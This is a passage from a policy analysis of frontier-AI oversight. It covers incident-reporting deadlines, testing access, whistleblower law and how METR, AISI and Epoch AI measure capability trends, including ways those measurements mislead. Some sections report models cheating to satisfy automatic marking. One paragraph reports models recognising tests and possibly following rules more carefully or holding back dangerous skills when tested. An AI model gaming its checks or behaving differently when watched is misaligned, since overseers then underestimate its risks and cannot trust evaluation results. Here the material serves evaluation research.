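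Reporting deadlines in the EU code depend on the type of harm and run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to in 2025. The AI Act itself requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

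Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that thieves have copied the weights of its best model, and nobody has been hurt. Under the EU code, it would send a first report by 6 March. Under SB 53, it would probably have nothing to report, because the theft has not led to death or injury. If the thieves later used the model to injure someone and the company found out on 1 June, it would have until 16 June to report to California. The state could therefore receive its first report more than three months after the company discovered the theft, which would delay any warning to other companies about the thieves' methods.

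Two other weaknesses reduce the number of reports. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that checks its models less will have less to report. California's definitions also apply only to models above the compute threshold, which most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Depending on how officials count the computing power used for related models, the law could fail to cover a serious incident involving one of the world's most capable systems.

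*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of the Californian law, says the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check them. The study defends this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the evidence the law produces now can inform stricter or looser laws later. It recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

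Congress could interrupt these reports. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If Congress passed such an override without adding federal reporting duties, officials would lose this series of reports just as the first full years of data became available.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

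Voluntary access has let American testers examine unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which a legislator writing a disclosure law in 2023 might not have thought to require. Voluntary agreements can also change quickly as the technology changes, and engineers who want to cooperate will explain things that reporting forms don't cover.

When companies can choose whether to be tested, the results can understate how common problems are. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious undisclosed problem. Half of those 20 refuse testing, as do eight of the other 80. The testers then examine 82 companies and find problems in ten, or 12%, when the true share is 20%. Of the 18 that refused, ten have a problem, or 56%. A government that relies on volunteers should therefore publish which companies declined and treat a refusal as mild evidence of a problem, though some companies will have innocent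 reasons for refusing.

Companies may also feel compelled to take part in voluntary schemes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asked whether the federal government might use its early-access reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company that expects trouble if it refuses is effectively compelled to comply, but no statute limits what officials may ask for, and the company has no clear way to appeal.

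Compulsion also has drawbacks, because each week that a government holds back a model delays the developer's sales and can delay defenders who would use the model to find flaws in their own software. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that a draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, that some industry officials pressed for 14, and that the final version set the limit at 30. Thirty days is ample for automated benchmarks but may be too short for a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work over several weeks. Companies could reduce the conflict between thorough testing and prompt release by giving testers earlier versions of a model while training continues.

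The public also has to pay for enough skilled staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the US testing centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the administration's AI plan gave it. If such a body got legal powers without more money, it would mostly collect documents that its staff didn't have time to read.

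In September 2026, a coalition of groups that agree on little else, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the federal framework. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for security reasons. But they argued that the standards, requirements and structure should be public, since the process could lead the government to deny or restrict public access to a model. This distinction is sensible, because companies could use the exact test questions to train for the test, but knowing who is tested, when and under what rules would not help them do so.

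The coalition also feared regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had largely been left out. Knowing the tests in advance lets a company prepare for them in a way its smaller rivals cannot. The testing centre also has a conflict of interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks both evaluating American companies' models and protecting those companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

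*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a partial remedy in which government agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would check whether companies meet those requirements. Companies could no longer set the standard and choose the auditor who judges them by it. Examiners might still grow close to the people they examine, so the government would have to rotate them or have others repeat some of their work.

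On balance, the case for requiring companies to report is strongest for serious incidents, basic facts about each frontier model, and regular figures on its internal use. Monitoring needs this information from every company, without gaps. Deeper technical work depends more on engineers' willingness to cooperate and can stay voluntary, provided that a company's withdrawal becomes public.

### Whistleblower protection

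Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company has missed a deadline or misdescribed a test, so protecting them is part of monitoring. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

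The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations and may be little help if the dangerous conduct is legal. An embedded evaluator employed by another organisation probably falls outside the act's definition too, and would depend on the contract between the two organisations.

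European law protects a wider range of whistleblowers. The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act's rules. The directive protects contractors, former staff and people working for suppliers as well as employees, and lets them report to an authority without first telling the company. New York's act has no comparable whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

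Legal protection works only if staff know what they may disclose. A government could require companies to state in every employment, severance and evaluation contract that confidentiality terms do not prevent anyone from reporting a safety concern to the authorities. This would cost companies almost nothing, and an official could check compliance by reading the contracts.

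## Measuring capabilities repeatedly and fitting a trend

An evaluator with access to successive models can give them all the same tests and estimate how fast capabilities are growing. The best-known series of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% reliability. A percentage score can't go above 100, and a test is saturated once models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Human working time has no upper limit, so evaluators can keep adding longer tasks, but they must pay people to do them.

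### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours. Where it lacks reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
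3. Staff try the model on a small practice set and choose the software that gives it tools and manages its work. This is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.
4. The model attempts each task in the main set six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and check that it had enough room to work.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the time horizon.

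Steps three to five typically take at least one or two weeks per model. The curve in the last step is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which the same curve puts at h × 2^(−1.39/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.7 would have an 89% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% horizon of about four hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

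To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, normally using only models that set a record when they came out:

log₂ h = a + d/D

In this formula, d is the release date in months, a is the starting level, and D is the doubling time. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

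Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The people METR times are new to each project, so an engineer who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" in much less time. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

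### From seven months to 3.6

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the next two record-holders, and METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information for the November level.

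| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026, when tested | 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, when reported | About a working week |

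When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 in January and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Progress since 2023 was faster, with a doubling time of about 129 days, or 4.2 months (95% interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

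By spring even the larger set of tasks was becoming too easy for the models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, who works there. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its central estimate for the model from 14.5 hours to 12. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

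METR replaced the task set in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Faisal reports that the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The seven-month figure averages over the slower years from 2019, so a doubling time of 3.6 months does not mean that progress became twice as fast between 2025 and 2026. The fairer comparison is with the 4.2 months that METR's data gave for models since 2023. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, lies inside the interval around that earlier estimate, so the pace may have quickened again in 2026 or may have been steady and fast for some time.

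Models did less well on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

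An official should choose a trend measured on tasks like those the risk involves. Success at hacking is easy to check, because a hacker either gets into a computer or doesn't, so a trend in tasks with checkable results is a reasonable guide to AI's hacking skill. It is a weaker guide to how soon AI could run a research programme by itself.

### The British government's series

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks similar trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems. AISI used automatically marked question sets, long written tasks such as laboratory protocols, simulated computer networks for AI agents to attack, and trials of how much a model helps people. Unless otherwise noted, AISI ran each model on each task ten times.

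AISI's cyber series uses METR's method. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time grew from less than ten minutes of expert work in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so the true pace could have been faster. The two end points alone establish only that the length grew at least sixfold (2.6 doublings) in about 28 months, or doubled at least every 11 months. The eight-month estimate depends on the models in between. AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long its tasks would take, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

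A second cyber measure groups tasks by the experience they require. Early in 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. These levels are easier to explain to a minister than a doubling time, but too coarse to show a change over a few months.

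In other fields AISI used people's scores as a fixed reference. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% on its biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. Models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Because scores on questions are only indirect evidence of what someone could do with a model's help, AISI also asked non-experts to write plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

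AISI's work also shows how much elicitation can change the results in a series. On a public set of programming problems in late 2024, the best outside software for running AI agents raised average success by almost 40% over a basic set-up with the same kind of model. Keeping the basic set-up allows fair comparisons between models but understates what a determined user could do. Always using the newest software gives a result closer to the real danger but mixes progress in models with progress in tools. Evaluators can avoid the choice by running both, though this costs more. AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

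### Combining many benchmarks on one scale

Time horizons are slow and expensive to measure. Dozens of cheaper benchmarks already exist, but each covers only part of the range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero on a hard test, and saturation similarly hides differences between the strongest models. They combine many benchmarks statistically into one scale, a method Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

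The method comes from school examinations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve METR uses. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together.

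Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if no single test is informative about both. Suppose a is 1 throughout. Model A scores 50% on an easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same test, which puts it two units above A. B scores 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is two units above B's ability. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, four units above A. The evaluator would have learned little from giving A the hard test, because A would have scored about 2%.

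The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a ten-point gain is half the difference between those two models. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0), and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4), with Epoch AI's published uncertainty intervals in parentheses.

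Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Another of its analyses found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The dates differ partly because the analyses use different measures and divide the data differently, so an official can reasonably say only that progress sped up some time in 2024.

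To check that the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested the curve's predictions on later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. This is a better test than checking which curve fits all the data best, because a flexible curve can fit well and still forecast badly.

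Epoch AI found that three of four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Recent training may have helped less there because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Another possible reason is that the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

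Anthropic's own version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can give an earlier reading than either series, since it comes from the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record of the measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company had taken text that its models had not been trained on, drawn from its own code, and calculated each model's log-perplexity:

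log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted these figures by model release date, from GPT-3.5 onwards, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the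 fit, so the steeper line is based on a handful of models from 2026.

The slow period also needs explaining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training and from the shift to reasoning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, the company was catching up, and the steep trend should flatten as it uses up the backlog.

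Pachocki expects something more lasting. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises his view that a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The catching-up account is simpler and fits what OpenAI has said about its own research, though it does not exclude help from AI. Because a backlog can only be used once, the losses of OpenAI's next few models will be better evidence than further analysis of the existing ones.

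Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its data for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and notes that the company admits its sample of test text is small. Kaplan has published a curve for Anthropic on which loss also falls over time, but differences in tokens and training data make it hard to compare the companies' losses.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation, published by METR on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they produce while working on a problem. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports. Loss also leaves out later training, which is how o3 could outscore GPT-4.5 despite having a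 higher loss. The sevenfold change in loss is therefore a reason to watch the next capability results closely, but it doesn't justify multiplying a forecast of hacking skill by seven.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose that in March 2026 an official wanted to know when models would be able to do a month of human work, which is 167 hours if a working year has 2,000. The trend formula rearranges to:

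months needed = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 24 months at a seven-month doubling time and 12 months at 3.6, so the official would expect month-long tasks in March 2028 or March 2027. The uncertainty about the starting point matters as much as the choice of trend:

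| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Months at a 7-month doubling | Months at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 12 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 6 |

The dates run from September 2026 to September 2028. The earliest date has passed, and METR estimated in its November update that the best models had a time horizon of about a week, so the official can drop the fastest combination.

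The November horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is much closer to the slow forecast than the fast one, although METR's update reported the fast trend. Eight months of growth from 16 hours in March would have produced a horizon of about 35 hours at the slow rate and 75 at the fast rate. But if the true horizon in March was 8.5 hours, growth to 40 hours by November implies a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about the fast rate. From the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled three times in a year, or once every four months. METR also changed its tasks between March and November, so the two figures may not be on quite the same scale.

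The official should therefore estimate the pace of progress by fitting a line through many models measured on the same tasks, never by comparing just two. The pace is also more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty.

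A working month is 2.1 doublings from the new starting point of 40 hours in November 2026. The forecast now reaches it in the summer of 2027 at the fast rate and in early 2028 at the slow one. The new data have narrowed the gap between the two forecasts from a year to about seven months.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a range for December that was reasonable at the time. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November level of about 40 hours was within the range, near the top.

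An AI with a 167-hour horizon would still have only a 50% chance of completing a well-specified project of that length that a computer can mark. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A department that wants to know when AI could replace a month of its own engineers' work should therefore expect a later date than the formula gives. It could estimate the delay by timing its staff on a few of its own projects and giving the same projects to each new model.

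## How capability measurements mislead and how to notice

A forecast such as the one for month-long tasks can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because the measurements behind it contain errors. Some errors make models look weaker than they are, others make them look stronger, and they may not cancel out. Most leave a sign that an official can look for, and most have a remedy, though several remedies are expensive.

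### Saturated tests and the cost of long tasks

Progress seems to stop on a saturated test scored out of 100. When models can do most of the tasks used to estimate a time horizon, the estimate depends on a few long tasks, so it can be too high or too low, and the interval around it widens. Claude Opus 4.5's central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to a discussion under *how to game the metr plot*.

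Estimates for earlier models also had wide intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

Running each task more often does little to narrow the interval. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, checked how often a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. Repeated runs mostly give the same result, so the evaluator needs new tasks.

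Long tasks are expensive to add. About four people typically attempt each of METR's tasks. If each of them works for 40 hours at £100 an hour, timing one week-long task costs £16,000 and timing 30 costs £480,000, not including the cost of designing them. Evaluators can't avoid this expense by stringing short tasks together, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

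Evaluators often estimate how long a long task takes a person instead of timing someone doing it. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite had measured lengths, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Anyone who relies on a time horizon of a day or longer should ask how many of the long tasks a person has completed while being timed.

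### Weak elicitation and undetected cheating

If testers give a model poor tools or restrict its work too tightly, its score will be too low. Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks of a certain length with a basic set-up and 56% with a better one, which is about the gain that Britain's AI Security Institute measured. On METR's curve, with a steepness β of 0.7, that gain is equivalent to a time horizon 1.9 times as long. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, testers who used the basic set-up would have missed between 3 and 6.5 months of progress.

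A score that keeps rising as testers put in more effort is a sign of weak elicitation. So are failures unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as a tool that crashes or a run that reaches its text limit. Testers can plot the score against their effort and stop when it levels off. They have to repeat this for every new model, which is hard to fit into the 30 days of early access that the American government can get.

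A model can inflate its score by cheating, for example by finding a way to satisfy the marking program without doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. In January it also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the marking contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

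### Leaked tests and tests that models recognise

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a published test can end up in the training data with its answers. The model will then do better on that test than on new problems of the same difficulty. Evaluators can detect this by comparing scores on public and private tasks.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, according to a March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). Most models perform about equally well with and without these tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of the note, identifies Claude Opus 4.6 as an exception. Its time horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, which would reduce it from 12 hours to about seven. The drop comes from the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. This is a reason to investigate whether the public tasks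 leaked into the model's training data, but it does not prove that they did, because the model may simply be good at such problems.

Private tasks are the main remedy. When METR runs them on open-weight models, it uses only providers that keep no data. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for mistakes, and the evaluator has to replace any that leak. Developers can also train for a test without seeing it, if they know its topics. *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's suite at the end of 2025, and their topics were public. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on those topics, without improving the model much at anything else.

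Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model might follow rules more carefully during a test, causing testers to underestimate how often it misbehaves. It might also hold back on a test of dangerous skills, causing them to underestimate those skills.

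A test that finds no misconduct is weak reassurance if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Testers can suspect this if the model behaves better in obviously artificial tests than in realistic ones, or worse after release than in testing. They can base tests on real work and compare the results with logs of ordinary use. However, realistic tests take longer to build, and the logs contain customers' private data and reveal misconduct only after it has happened.

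### Tasks that a computer can mark

Evaluators like tasks that a computer can mark, because people mark slowly and disagree with each other. Developers also like to train models on such tasks, so the tests concentrate on the kind of work that models do best. People who judge models by their scores will therefore overestimate how much they can do in an ordinary job.

Figures from inside companies give an idea of the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on this research work, while the best horizon on METR's new tasks was about 40 hours. The two figures may come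 from different models, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gap.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found an even larger gap at the 80% level. The horizons Naam inferred from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam concluded that the well-known charts are badly misleading about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. But Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into horizons, which adds error, and some of the tasks staff give AI may be impossible.

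The 80% horizon is also a doubtful basis for comparison. METR fits a two-parameter curve to each model's results, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent. In January METR (2026) warned that a model's 80% horizon could fall because the model had improved at long tasks, which flattens the curve. According to the March note, other reasonable curves would raise 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower 50% horizons by up to 35%. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are already about ten times too high. If Moss is right, Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. A government should not tie a decision to the 80% figure while analysts disagree about whether it is too high or too low.

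Growth rates in time horizons may carry over between fields better than the horizons themselves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. But these are also fields where a computer can check the answers. Nguyen and Fithian cite two less encouraging results. METR found little correlation in video understanding between how long a task took people and whether AI succeeded, and Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation across a broad range of paid work.

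The remedy is to have people judge complete pieces of real work. If two people each spend two hours marking each of 100 attempts, that takes 400 hours, or about ten person-weeks. A department could do that once or twice a year for its most important tasks and use automatic tests in between.

### Changes of test suite

Evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy, but new tasks can change the scores of old models. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but the revised scores made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the estimate of yearly growth from about tenfold to 17-fold.

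An analyst who missed the change could make a worse mistake by comparing GPT-5's old score with a later model's new score. This would add 55% to the later model's apparent lead, which is about 0.6 of a doubling, or two to four months of progress that didn't happen.

The evaluator can reveal the break by testing some of the same models on both suites, and can repair the series by retesting all the older models. Retesting takes computing time and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws an old model. A government that funds evaluations could include in the agreement a requirement that developers keep a few retired models available for testing. It should also ask for the old and new series side by side for at least one round, since readers can't tell from a single corrected line how much the correction mattered.

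### Stronger models inside companies

Public measurements lag behind the models companies have. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, sometimes long after testing began, and it lacks the staff to test every model. In mid-2026 its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

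Suppose a company's best internal model is four months ahead of the best public one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model's horizon would be about 2.2 times as long as the public model's. As long as the lead stays at four months, the public trend has the right slope but runs four months late. If companies start to hold models back for longer, the public trend slows even though internal progress does not. A release far above the trend, or staff who describe relying on models that nobody outside can use, would suggest that companies are holding models back for longer.

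The best remedy is to date each model by when the company first used it internally. Companies are reluctant to publish such details. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Reporting a date and one test score to the government in confidence would reveal less to competitors and would be enough to track the lead.

### Errors in the human timings

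A time horizon depends on how long people take to do the tasks, which is also uncertain. METR's analysis treated each task's human time as exact. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for the uncertainty.

Including the uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because it increases the average time people need. The largest effect came from a hypothetical systematic error. If the people METR hired were all faster or all slower than average by the amount people typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

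The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as expected, because multiplying all the horizons by 2.3 shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. Forecast dates do shift. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the date when models reach a given task length could move by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

METR's trend line would be too shallow if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, relative to the short ones. If the short tasks' times were right but the long tasks' times should have been doubled, a rise that METR measured as six doublings would really have been seven, and the true doubling time would be a seventh shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this with public data and asked METR for the rest. METR could also settle the question by having the same people attempt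 both short and long tasks, though it would have to pay them for weeks of work.

### Whether capability has a true scale

METR's trend treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian examined this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

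As before, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The model's ability is α, and the steepness, β, is the same for all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let it bend as long as it never decreases.

The line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

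To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were better than those from a straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement was concentrated in models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models it was within the margin of error. Current models are well past the flat region, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another among tasks longer than those METR had tested, and progress across it would look faster than it was.

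Some critics argue that no test can measure how much better one model is than another, so scores can rank models but can't show how fast they improve. In METR's figures, for example, the time horizon rose from five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 with Claude Opus 4.6 three months later. That increase was larger than all previous progress in AI if measured in hours, but about an eighth of the total since GPT-3.5 if measured in doublings.

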